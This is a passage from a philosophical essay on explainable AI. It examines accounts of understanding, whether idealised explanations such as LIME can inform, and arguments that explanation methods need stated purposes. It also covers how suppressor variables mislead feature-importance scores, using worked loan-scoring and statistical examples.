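A developer needs a structural model that includes the training data. A developer with a functional model of the classifier in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf and husky experiment might know that it mistakes huskies in snow for wolves. To repair it, the developer also has to know that every wolf in the training pictures stood in snow. Páez makes a similar point about patterns in past data that later stop holding. After mass layoffs, for example, many reliable borrowers would be new to their jobs. A developer who knew why the formula favors long employment could predict that it would start rejecting them.

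*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how" to do or decide something, and allows degrees of both. Leue and colleagues draw on earlier work by Speith and colleagues that places the relevant abilities on a range from recognising something to designing it. An applicant could manage with abilities close to recognising, while a developer needs those close to designing.

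### Páez's argument for starting with understanding

Páez thinks that researchers should settle what understanding is before they design explanation methods. His argument, including its development in a later book chapter, has three premises:

1. The purpose of explaining a model or a decision is to make it understandable to the people with a stake in it.
2. Without an account of what it means to understand a model or a decision, methods of explanation have no well-defined goal.
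3. The account should be pragmatic, which means that it depends on what people need to do and judges their understanding by their success in using the system.

He concludes that researchers should study which methods help which users to succeed, instead of looking for a general definition of explanation.

Wachter and colleagues would dispute the first premise, since they offer counterfactual explanations to help people act "rather than merely understand". Páez could reply that successful action is a sign of understanding. But an applicant who waits a year because a letter told them to may get the loan without understanding anything. One successful action is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and his account needs success across a range of tasks.

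The second premise is too strong. Doctors could treat pain before anyone had a good theory of it, because patients could tell them whether a treatment helped. People judge their own understanding less reliably than their own pain, as the illusion of explanatory depth shows. Researchers therefore need an agreed way to test for understanding, though they may not need a complete theory of it.

Páez supports the third premise by arguing that traditional theories of explanation do not fit neural networks. Those theories require every statement in an explanation to be true, and he thinks nobody can meet this condition for an opaque model. In his later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, he replies to Erasmus and colleagues, who count a full list of a network's weights as an explanation. He objects that such a list describes one artefact and contains no general law. He also claims that nobody can verify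 the weights, partly because many different settings could produce equally accurate predictions. This second objection fails because whoever holds the trained model can read its weights from a file, even if training could have produced others. His better point is that people cannot make sense of the weights once they have them.

The pragmatic account does not depend on that dispute. Following Ylikoski, Kuorikoski and De Regt, Páez holds that people show their understanding of a system in what they can do with it. People who understand a system can say what would happen if its inputs were different, and may be able to repair it, improve it, profit from it or game it. The standard varies with the user, so a doctor can understand a diagnostic model well enough for medicine without understanding it as its developer does.

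Páez also proposes replacing the term "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". This would avoid suggesting that LIME and SHAP provide explanations in the sense used in the philosophy of science. The new term would also cover diagrams, examples and simplified models, which can help people understand without being explanations in that sense. But a new name does not make the tests easier to design, and researchers could use "understandable" as loosely as they now use "explainable".

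### Can a false description give understanding?

LIME describes a model as a weighted sum even when the model is a neural network that works differently. Some critics say such a description can only rationalise a decision, as people do when they invent a respectable reason for something they have already done. Babic and colleagues, writing about health care in 2021, called the result "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe they understand the model better.

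Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates this criticism as an argument. The model that provides the explanation computes a different function from the original model. It is also imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different output. An explanation from such a model probably does not provide significant understanding, so post-hoc explanations do not provide it.

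Fleisher accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, because scientists also learn from models that misdescribe the world. One example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract each other, although no such molecules exist. But it correctly implies that halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature will roughly double its pressure, and a student who learns this understands gases better.

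His second example has even less realistic assumptions. Vampire bats that have fed will share blood with bats that have not. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists use a model in which pairs of bats repeatedly choose whether to help each other. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove the effects of chance, which makes it easier to see that bats do better in the long run if they return favours.

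According to Fleisher, LIME's inaccuracies have similar benefits. A weighted sum is simple enough to follow. When LIME sets a minor feature's weight to zero, the reader can see that the feature hardly affected the decision. And because LIME considers only small changes to the input, it focuses on the changes an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

Fleisher's examples show that the third step is false as a general rule, but they don't show that any particular LIME explanation is a good idealisation. He acknowledges that LIME and SHAP often identify different features as most important, and that well-supported uses may currently be rare. Physicists also know when the gas law stops being accurate. In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter also compare explanation methods to scientific models, but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. Experts can use an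 approximation because they know its limits, but lay people may mistake it for a description of how the model really works.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts the need to know where an explanation departs from the model, and adds that inherently interpretable models are simplifications too, because they represent a complicated world imperfectly. This comparison does not help the refused applicant much, because LIME's weighted sum may misdescribe the decision. The small loan tree may be a crude guide to who repays, but its path describes the decision exactly, because the tree made the decision.

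### What the underground map leaves out

Like Sokol and Flach, Páez uses an underground railway map to show how an inaccurate picture can help. The map distorts distances and misplaces tunnels, but it has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges. The distortions don't matter to a passenger who wants to know where to change trains. But the false distances could mislead someone deciding whether to walk to the next station, and an engineer who relied on the map to dig a new tunnel might hit an old one. Páez calls such representations "true enough", a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who adds that what is true enough for one purpose may not be for another.

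The same test works for LIME. Suppose the bank changes its formula so that every thousand pounds of debt above £10,000 takes three points off the score instead of one. An applicant earns £48,000, owes £8,000 and has six years in the job, which gives a score of 48 − 8 + 12 = 52. LIME uses small changes to the inputs and finds that each thousand pounds of debt lowers the score by one point. This is correct for an applicant deciding whether to pay off £2,000, which would raise the score to 54.

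But suppose the applicant wants to borrow £5,000 for a car before applying. Using LIME's weight, the applicant would expect a score of 47, which is still enough for the loan. But the debt would rise to £13,000, which lowers the score by 10 points for the first £10,000 and 9 for the rest. The actual score would be 48 − 19 + 12 = 41, and the bank would refuse. LIME's explanation of this case would be even less useful to an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats people with large debts, because it does not show the new rule.

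Leaving out minor features can also be harmful. If postcode has a small effect on the score, an applicant who is not going to move loses little when a short explanation omits it, but an auditor checking for discrimination may be looking for that effect. Fleisher himself requires accuracy when a bank has to justify its decision. If the bank tells an applicant that their income was too low when the decision depended on something else, it has not given them the explanation they are owed.

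His reply to the rationalisation objection therefore succeeds only under two conditions. A false description can help people understand a model if it is accurate about what they need to know and they do not rely on it for anything else. The bank can check the first condition by running its model on changed inputs, but checking the second requires testing the explainee.

### What a test would have to ask

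Ylikoski lists three ways people show that they understand something: controlling it, predicting what it will do, and explaining it to others. The wider the range of cases they can deal with, the better they understand it. To test whether an applicant understands the bank's original formula, a tester could explain the refusal, take the explanation away, and ask whether the bank would lend to someone who earns £42,000, owes £3,000 and has three years in the job. It would, because the score is exactly 45. An applicant who had only memorised the reasons for the first refusal would have to guess.

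The clerk with the card would also get this right, so the tester should also ask about failures, such as which reliable borrowers the formula would reject. A good answer would be people who have just moved to a better job. Someone who earns £46,000, owes £3,000 and started a new job last week scores only 43. To give this answer, the explainee has to connect the formula with what they know about borrowers.

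The tester should include some questions that the explanation cannot answer. If asked whether short employment causes people to default, for example, the explainee should say that the formula cannot show this. Such questions would identify people who read too much into a simple explanation.

The form of the questions matters too. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, psychologists asked people either to explain in detail how a policy works or to list their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Only explaining how the policy works exposed the illusion of explanatory depth. So a tester should ask explainees how the model reaches its decisions, not why they agree with it. Sokol and Flach suggest that a program could conduct such an interview, in as much detail as the explainee's purpose requires.

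Testing understanding with only one kind of question can give a misleading result. Páez describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which participants received advice from an AI system. Participants who saw rule-based explanations became better at identifying the factor that had decided the advice, but no better at predicting the advice in new situations.

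## The argument that an explanation needs a stated purpose

Someone who wants to dispute a piece of advice might call the rule-based explanations in van der Waa and colleagues' experiment a success, while someone who has to plan around future advice would call them a failure. Several critics have turned this kind of observation into a general objection to research on explanation methods. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

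1. Every explanation shows some facts about a model and omits others.
2. Which omissions matter depends on what the explainee wants to do.
3. Researchers have not agreed on any definition of a good explanation that applies whatever the purpose, or on a ground truth, meaning a known right answer to check explanations against.
4. A method with no stated purpose therefore has no standard by which it could fail.

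*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives an early version of this argument. Researchers normally judge a model by how accurately it predicts new cases. If accuracy were all that mattered, nobody would need an explanation, so a demand for one suggests that people have some other aim. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk, which was accurate because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have treated patients with asthma less aggressively and put them in danger.

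Lipton found that papers on interpretability gave many different motives, such as trust, fairness and learning about causes, but that few explained precisely what they meant by interpretability or why it was important. Lipton asked researchers who propose post-hoc methods to set a clear objective and present evidence that their method achieves it. When researchers have formulated the problem badly, Lipton wrote, "neither algorithms nor experiments are sufficient to address the underlying problem".

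*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) later gave a general principle for matching methods to aims. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) criticizes common practice on the same grounds. The first misconception it lists is that explanation methods can be free of purpose, and the second is that one best technique could serve every purpose. It describes a typical paper that mentions trust or debugging in its introduction, presents some theorems and attractive images, and wins on a benchmark invented for the paper, but never makes clear who would use the method or for what.

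### What an explanation leaves out

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the clearest reason to accept the first premise. It compares an explanation to a statistic such as an average. An average reduces a long list of incomes to one number, and SHAP reduces a whole model, together with one case and the distribution of the data, to one number per input feature. Many different models can have the same explanation, just as many different lists of incomes have the same average.

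In the original loan example, an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan for the refused applicant. That is true under the bank's formula, but it would also be true if the bank ignored debt and employment and lent to everyone who earned at least £45,000. The two models would treat other applicants very differently. Someone with an income of £46,000, a debt of £20,000 and a brand-new job would get the loan under the simple rule, but the formula gives them only 26 points.

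Freiesleben and König think this loss is unavoidable, because models can be as complex as their developers like while explanations have to be simple. They are therefore not very troubled by experiments in which researchers altered a model until SHAP or LIME produced whatever explanation they wanted. They argue that each method still correctly describes one aspect of the model, and that nobody can fool all the methods all the time. This argument won't reassure an auditor who has only one explanation, chosen by the bank.

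The premise is weaker for inherently interpretable models. The small loan tree leaves out nothing about how it reaches a decision, though it leaves out facts about the past loans used to build it. The argument is therefore mainly a criticism of post-hoc methods.

### The applicant's age

Buchholz divides the choice of a method into four questions: what someone wants to explain, to whom, how and why. These questions are connected by the principle that people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers their end, as when they use a hammer to drive a nail or a bow to play a violin sonata. Judging whether a method is suitable therefore requires specifying the end in enough detail, and Buchholz observes that the European Union's data protection regulation and its draft AI Act required transparency without doing so. Naming the audience is not enough, because one person can have several ends.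 A loan applicant might want to know why the bank refused her and also, out of curiosity, how the system works.

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) lists six uses of explanations: improving a model, assessing its capabilities, supporting decisions, adapting how people control it, learning about a subject, and auditing. Freiesleben and König add that these purposes can conflict, so that an explanation designed for one is wrong for another. Their example is a counterfactual explanation that mentions a person's age.

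Suppose the bank's formula also takes off one point for every year of the applicant's age above 50. An applicant aged 58 earns £46,000, owes £5,000 and has spent four years in the job. The score is 46 − 5 + 8 − 8 = 41, four points short of a loan. Each of these changes alone would have been enough:

- an income of £50,000
- a debt of £1,000
- six years in the job
- an age of 54.

An applicant who wants to get the loan next time has no use for the last item, because they can't become younger, so a method meant to guide action should leave it out. But an applicant who suspects discrimination needs that item, because it shows that the bank would have lent to someone who differed only in age. A method that always left out age would hide the best evidence for a complaint.

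Even with age left out, not all of the other three items are good advice. An applicant who read the third item and waited two years would then be 60 and score 46 − 5 + 12 − 10 = 43, so the bank would refuse again. The counterfactual held age constant, but the applicant would get older while waiting and would need four years in total to reach 45. Buchholz cites a similar objection by Karimi and colleagues, who point out that counterfactual explanations ignore the causal relationships in the world where people act on them. Buchholz concludes that counterfactuals are suitable for contesting a decision but that nobody should use them as advice. This seems too strict, since the advice about income and debt was sound and a program could easily allow for ageing. The example fits better with Freiesleben and König's view that advice needs counterfactuals designed for that purpose.

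Researchers also measure the quality of counterfactuals in ways that assume a purpose. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists the usual criteria, which include changing as little as possible, changing few features, and not changing anything that a person cannot change. Many of these criteria conflict, and researchers who propose new methods generally report better results on the ones they selected. The last criterion counts the statement about being 54 as a failure, whatever the applicant wants it for. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who support the argument for stated purposes, make the same assumption when they call a counterfactual that changes age or race "practically useless", because it is useless only as advice.

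### Two correct answers about importance

Even a fully known model doesn't always supply a ground truth for explanations of it. For the bank's original formula, without the age rule, LIME and SHAP both give correct numbers for the first applicant's income, debt and years in the job. LIME's weights of 1, −1 and 2 make years in the job look most important, while the SHAP scores of −10, −3 and −4 make income look most important.

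*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) describes a common test in which researchers remove or alter one feature at a time and compare the change in the output with the feature's importance score. If a tester replaces each of the applicant's values with the average, the loan score rises by 10 for income, 3 for debt and 4 for years in the job, which matches SHAP exactly. If the tester instead increases each value by one unit, the score changes by 1, −1 and 2, which matches LIME. Each method passes one version of the test and fails the other, so to choose between the versions, the tester has to know whether the explainee wants to compare the applicant with the average or find out what a small change would do.

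Freiesleben and König say that without a stated purpose, benchmarks become "advertisement space". Researchers define a property, design a method to have it, and then use that property to grade other methods that may serve quite different purposes. Freiesleben and König think researchers could restore a kind of ground truth by measuring how well each method serves a fixed purpose.

Bordt and colleagues contrast feature attribution methods with the definitions of a computable function that mathematicians proposed in the 1930s. Those definitions looked different, but mathematicians proved them equivalent, which was a good reason to think that they had captured the intuitive idea. Feature attribution methods are all presented as measuring importance, but they often give very different scores for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

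Bordt and colleagues, however, ask only that a method answer a clear question, not that its purpose be stated. They think counterfactual explanations do this, because they tell people what would have to change to get a different prediction. This weaker requirement is enough to make a method testable. The bank can rerun its formula with an income of £50,000 and see whether the decision changes. But the four changes that would have got the 58-year-old a loan are all correct answers to the same question, so the question doesn't determine which one to show when a method can show only one.

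### From explanation to trust

A paper can also name a purpose and still give readers no way to tell whether its method serves that purpose. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, find this problem in a pattern of reasoning that they think is implicit in many publications, including the paper that introduced LIME. They reconstruct the pattern roughly as follows:

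1. An explanation method makes a model explainable to the people who use it, such as a bank's staff.
2. Those users can then justify the model's decisions to the people affected by them.
3. The justification explains the model to those people and convinces them, so they trust the model.

The first step lacks a clear test because researchers have not agreed on what a method must do to make a model explainable. The move from the second step to the third also lacks support. Renftle and colleagues see no compelling reason why a justification should convince anyone, even if the person giving it understands the model. For example, a loan officer might see from the SHAP scores that the 58-year-old applicant lost points for age, and say so. The applicant may understand this perfectly and trust the bank less than before.

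The pattern also suggests that people need explanations to trust a model. Renftle and colleagues reply that people may trust it because of its past performance or the reputation of those who promote it. They argue that nobody has established that explainability is sufficient or necessary for trust. Their argument is conceptual, so it does not show that explanations never increase trust. An experiment could show that a particular explanation increased trust in a particular group, but the general chain of reasoning can't replace that experiment.

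Renftle and colleagues would rather start from the questions people ask. They imagine Alice, whose spam filter has caught an email, and list seven questions she might have. They conclude that current methods answer only one of them, which is how the filter distinguishes spam from other email. They think these methods are all attempts to represent a complicated model as a simple function of attributes people can interpret, such as the sender's domain.

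This conclusion is too narrow because it excludes the question of why the filter caught this particular email. They think a full answer must include how developers trained the filter. But if Alice learns that the email would have reached her without the words "free money", she has at least part of an answer. Their criticism of the chain from methods to trust doesn't depend on this point.

### Counting methods, definitions and user studies

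Freiesleben and König deliberately do not name the papers they criticize, so it is unclear how common the problem is. Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure it by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims in each of 617 explainability papers. The papers came from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, although the detailed results also include one conference from 2025. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56% included experiments on faithfulness, 11% included a user study, and 11% contained a formal definition of interpretability or explainability.

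None of the survey's 20 questions was directly about whether a paper stated a purpose. The lack of a formal definition is weak evidence that a purpose is missing, because a researcher can state in plain English that a method should help developers find faults. The closest question was whether a paper claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or improving its performance, and 76% did. This result fits poorly with the picture of a field that explains models for no reason. However, the survey recorded only claims, so it can't show whether the benefits were real or came from the explanations. Also, only a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanations, the argument's main target, while about half were mainly about models that are interpretable by construction.

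The language model's coding of the papers is uncertain too. The researchers answered a random 25 of the more than 12,000 pairs of papers and questions themselves, and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Mistakes matter most for rare features. A model that wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time would find user studies in 12% of papers even if there were none. User studies are fairly easy to recognise, so the figure for them is probably more reliable than the one for formal definitions.

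Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a much lower figure for tests with people. Their database search found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and removed 16 that were off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested a method with people, which is 54% of the papers they assessed and 0.7% of the original total.

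The title's claim is based on the second percentage, which is almost certainly too low. The search terms did not include "user study", one of the most common names for this kind of research, and nobody read the other 18,000 papers. Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. The 54% is more informative, because it means nearly half of the papers that used such phrases had not tested their methods with people. Some tests were also poor. Researchers asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, or had them compare a new explanation with one that contained obvious mistakes.

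Other reviews report similar findings. According to Suh and colleagues, Nauta and colleagues reviewed about 300 papers and found that one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples, and one in five tested a method with users. Stefanowski cites a review in which 97% of papers said that explanations serve users, though most of them included no user study. Comparing what papers claim with what they test addresses the critics' complaint more directly than counting user studies alone.

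Freiesleben and König list the belief that every method needs a user study as another misconception, because some purposes do not involve human performance. If a method estimates a quantity, for example, researchers can compare its speed and accuracy with those of other methods. But researchers who claim that their explanations help users need evidence about users to support that claim.

### Practitioners who find explanations helpful

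In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of people who use these methods, 15 of the 34 respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 26 said that explanations had helped with their goals, 15 of them significantly and 11 moderately. At least seven people must therefore have found explanations helpful without knowing how to check them.

Moshkovitz and colleagues think that people benefit from using explanations informally, and would benefit more with better foundations. They also mention earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Both could be true of different people. A developer who looks where an explanation points and finds a fault has good evidence that it helped, even without a way to measure its quality. This supports the argument, because the developer could judge the explanation by whether it served their purpose.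 A person who wanted to increase trust, one of the two most common goals in the survey, has no such test unless they also know whether the model deserves trust.

The answers about how people chose their methods are less reassuring. Just over half chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular, while 29.4% mentioned rigorous research. The survey had only 34 respondents, 24 of them in academia and six in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

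### Is faithfulness enough?

The argument seems to leave out faithfulness. An explanation that inaccurately describes the model is a poor basis for complaining, finding a fault or getting a loan. If faithfulness matters for every purpose, researchers could test for it without stating a purpose.

Some tests can show that an explanation method has failed without reference to its purpose. In one that Nauta and colleagues describe, researchers replace a model's learned parameters with random numbers, then run the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have reflected what the model learned. The method has then failed regardless of what the explainee wanted, so it is strictly false that a method without a purpose has no standard by which it could fail. A more careful conclusion would be that such a method has no standard by which it could succeed. Nauta and colleagues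 call the randomisation test necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can change along with the model and still be wrong.

More demanding tests are harder to apply without a purpose. LIME and SHAP were both accurate on the loan formula, but each passed only one version of the test. Fidelity, another common measure, compares the outputs of a simple stand-in model with those of the original. Nauta and colleagues share Rudin's objection to such stand-ins, and cite a proof that for any classifier there is another with the same outputs but arbitrarily different explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that tests for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, measure different things, so one method can pass some and fail others.

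They accept that faithfulness is usually necessary but reply that it is rarely sufficient. In their example, a saliency map correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram, but a radiologist who has already seen the lesion learns nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next. They also accept that faithfulness may not be needed in some cases, such as when someone only wants to decide whether to rely on an answer. For instance, a user who spots a false statement in a language model's stated reasons may be right to reject its answer, whether or not those reasons produced it.

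This reply is convincing, and the age example strengthens it. A letter that tells the 58-year-old applicant only about income and debt is accurate and could pass a test that checks each statement against the formula, but the applicant would still not learn about the age rule.

### Methods before theory

Engineers often build useful things before anyone understands why they work. For example, researchers recently found successful designs for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, long before they had a theory to explain the success. Explanation methods might develop the same way, and demanding definitions and purposes could then slow useful work.

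Moshkovitz and colleagues think this possibility is unlikely. Deep learning had a clear measure of progress, since predictions became more accurate and researchers agreed on benchmarks. Research on explanations has no such measure, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion.

The reply works, but it supports less than they want. The people who built image classifiers had no theory, but they had a stated task and could see when a network failed at it. By analogy, explanation methods need a task with a visible result, but they do not need formal definitions first. In Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf and husky experiment, the researchers knew which fault they had put into the classifier and could count how many students noticed it. For tasks like that, trial and error might produce good methods without much theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves do not want researchers to stop developing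 methods, and they propose checking automatic scores against people's performance on specific tasks.

They also consider the objection that quick, informal methods bring benefits sooner than slow work on foundations. They answer that foundations may lead to larger and more lasting advances, but their surveys don't provide evidence for this prediction.

Researchers who simply want to know how models work might reject the demand for a purpose. Freiesleben and König answer that, without an accepted definition of explainability, only a purpose connects a technique to the real world. They advise researchers who cannot think of any situation in which their explanation would help someone to "trash the technique". This advice is too harsh, because Bordt and colleagues' requirement provides another connection. A method that answers a clear question about a model can be right or wrong before anyone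 has a use for the answer.

Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods presented as useful to particular people, not research whose main goal is a scientific understanding of the inside of models. They accept that understanding a model may sometimes be the purpose, which other critics dispute. This exception does not cover researchers who also claim that their method will help doctors or loan applicants, because they have then stated a purpose that others can test.

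## Importance scores that answer no defined question

Researchers who develop feature attribution methods usually name purposes for them, such as finding bias, making discoveries or deciding what to change, but seldom define what it means for a feature to be important. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that popular methods cannot reliably serve any of these purposes. Their main evidence is a model with two features, one of which has no connection with the target (the quantity the model predicts) but can still get the larger weight.

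### Blood pressure and age

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure by 20 points and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people, say from 120 at age 30 to 140 at age 70. A reading of 140 then means that a 30-year-old is ill and a 70-year-old is well. A doctor can't learn anything about whether a patient has the disease from age alone, but needs to know the age to interpret the reading.

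A model trained on such patients would learn to subtract the part of the reading that comes from age. Age is then a suppressor variable. It isn't statistically associated with the target, but it improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from a feature that is. Haufe and colleagues give this example without the figures, and they believe that suppressors are widespread in real data. Lighting or weather could be a suppressor in photographs.

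### Deriving the weights

In Haufe and colleagues' Example A, the target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature 1 is Y plus noise, and feature 2 is only noise. The two noises are normally distributed with mean zero, variances of 0.8 and 0.5 respectively, and a correlation of 0.8. Because the noises are correlated, feature 2 can help estimate the noise in feature 1.

1. The covariance of the two noises is their correlation times their standard deviations, or 0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5 ≈ 0.506.
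2. The best estimate of the noise in feature 1 is feature 2 multiplied by the covariance and divided by feature 2's variance. This is 0.506 / 0.5 ≈ 1.012 times feature 2.
3. Subtracting the estimate gives feature 1 − 1.012 × feature 2, which equals Y plus the leftover noise. The variance of that noise is 0.8 − 0.506² / 0.5 ≈ 0.288, down from 0.8.
4. The leftover noise is independent of feature 2, so feature 2 has nothing more to contribute. The best possible rule predicts +1 if the result is positive and −1 otherwise.
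5. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no prediction. Haufe and colleagues scale them so that their squares add up to 1, which means dividing by √(1² + 1.012²) ≈ 1.423. The weights become 0.70 and −0.71.

Feature 2 thus gets a slightly larger weight than feature 1, ignoring the sign, even though feature 2 alone predicts Y no better than a coin toss. Feature 1 alone predicts Y correctly about 87% of the time, and the two together do so about 97% of the time.

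How the weights compare depends partly on the units. Feature 1 varies more than feature 2, and expressed per standard deviation, the weights become 0.94 and 0.50. On that scale, the informative feature in Example A always ranks first, whatever the variances and the correlation. This weakens a further case in Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, where the suppressor's weight is more than twice as large as the informative feature's. But no change of units makes the suppressor's weight zero.

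In Example B, feature 1 equals Y minus feature 2, and feature 2 is independent of Y. Adding the two features recovers Y exactly, so the best weights are 1 and 1. If Y is 5 and feature 2 is 3, feature 1 is 2 and the model outputs 5. The output always equals Y, so it is statistically independent of feature 2, even though the two features have equal weight.

These models are weighted sums of two numbers, about as simple as a model can be, so Haufe and colleagues think that inherently interpretable models have the same problem as post-hoc explanations. Anyone can read the weights, but understanding what a weight is for also requires knowing how the features relate to each other in the data.

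### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum condition for importance scores, called the statistical association property. If a method gives a feature a score that differs from zero by more than chance, then the feature must be statistically associated with the target. In symbols, with eⱼ for the score of feature Xⱼ,

eⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ P(Y | Xⱼ) ≠ P(Y)

The right-hand side means that learning the feature's value changes the probabilities of the target's values. The condition doesn't require every associated feature to have a nonzero score, so even a useless method that scored every feature at zero would satisfy it.

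Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that common methods produce in Example A. When feature 1 is 0.3 and feature 2 is −0.9, the model's output is 0.70 × 0.3 + 0.71 × 0.9 ≈ 0.85, so it predicts +1.

| Method | What the number means | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | change in the output per unit of the feature | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, treating features as independent | share of the output's distance from its average | 0.21 | 0.64 |
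| Nearest counterfactual | change needed to reach the point where the prediction flips | −0.60 | +0.61 |
| Permutation importance | rise in average squared error after shuffling the feature | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pattern | covariance between the feature and the output | 0.91 | 0 |

SHAP scores are all in units of the output, so the objection about units does not apply to them, but here SHAP still gives the suppressor (feature 2) three times as much credit as the informative feature. LIME approximately recovers the gradient. Integrated gradients, which add up the model's gradients on a path from a reference input to the actual one, also give the suppressor a non-zero score. Earlier work by Kindermans and colleagues showed the same for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through a network's layers. Pattern avoids the mistake because it uses the training data as well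 as the model. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), which measures how the average output varies with a feature's value, also avoids it.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) also tested the methods on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The two classes of image differed only in two patches on the left. A distracting pattern unrelated to the class covered the upper left patch and a third patch in the upper right corner, so a classifier could use the upper right to remove the distraction from the upper left. The researchers measured how often a method scored a class-related pixel above an unrelated one, which would happen half the time by chance. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 60%, even when the classifiers were almost perfect. SHAP did moderately well,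 and Pattern and FIRM came close to 100%. Permutation importance even gave the lower left patch, which contained only signal, much less importance than the upper right corner, which contained none. Looking only at the highest-ranked features would therefore not solve the problem.

### Bias, discovery and interventions

A large score for a sensitive feature does not show that a model is biased. Suppose the bank's city applicants earn £10,000 a year more than its country applicants on average, pay £10,000 more in rent, and repay their loans equally often. A good model might take ten points off for a city address to cancel out the effect of the higher incomes. An auditor who saw the negative score could wrongly conclude that the bank disfavours people in cities. If the bank deleted the address to satisfy the auditor, country applicants would get fewer loans even though they repay just as well.

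The score would still correctly show that a city applicant gets ten points fewer than a country applicant with the same income, debt and employment. If the feature were sex instead of address, a law might forbid that deduction whatever its function. Haufe and colleagues similarly accept, in the case of hiring, that a non-zero weight on a protected attribute needs investigating, but the weight alone does not show whether the model exploits the attribute or corrects for it.

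Researchers can mistake a suppressor for a discovery. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between women and men, although the disease is equally common in both. A clinician who learns that a model relies on sex to predict the disease may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk, while one who knows that the disease is unrelated to sex may reject an excellent model for using sex.

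Yet the statistical association property is too strict for some discoveries. The following example is equivalent to one in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024). Half of all people carry one gene variant, half independently carry another, and a disease affects exactly those who have one variant but not both. Carriers and non-carriers of either variant are equally likely to be ill, so neither variant alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine who has it. Under Haufe and colleagues' definition of the property, any non-zero score for either gene would be an error, even though they mention interactions between genes as something researchers hope to find.

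Ewald and colleagues distinguish between a feature's association with the target on its own and its association once other features are known. Age has only the second kind in the blood-pressure example. They point out that no single score can show both. A doctor who wants to know which biomarkers are related to a disease needs the first kind, while a doctor deciding whether a blood test can safely be dropped needs to know if the test adds anything to the others.

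The confusion could do the most harm when people plan interventions. In Example B, raising feature 2 from 3 to 4 in the real world would lower feature 1 from 2 to 1 and leave both the target and the model's output at 5. But editing only the recorded value of feature 2 would raise the output to 6. A counterfactual explanation describes this second change. That may be all a loan applicant cares about, since the bank acts on the output. But staff in an intensive care unit want the patient to survive, and a change that improves only the predicted outcome doesn't help them.

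### The charge of circularity

Haufe and colleagues blame these misreadings on researchers designing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, introduced LIME without defining which features it would be correct to highlight, so that "the algorithm itself is considered to be the definition of feature importance". That definition is circular, because LIME cannot be wrong about importance if importance is whatever LIME measures.

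LIME does address a defined problem, since it has to match the model's outputs near the case being explained, and a poor fit counts as failure. But Ribeiro and colleagues say LIME helps with a different problem. They imagine a doctor who sees that LIME has highlighted a patient's sneezing and headache as evidence of flu, and who can then decide whether to trust the prediction. For that, the doctor needs the highlighted features to be signs of flu. In Example A the model is already a weighted sum, so LIME could fit it perfectly and still mislead a doctor who expected every highlighted feature to be a symptom.

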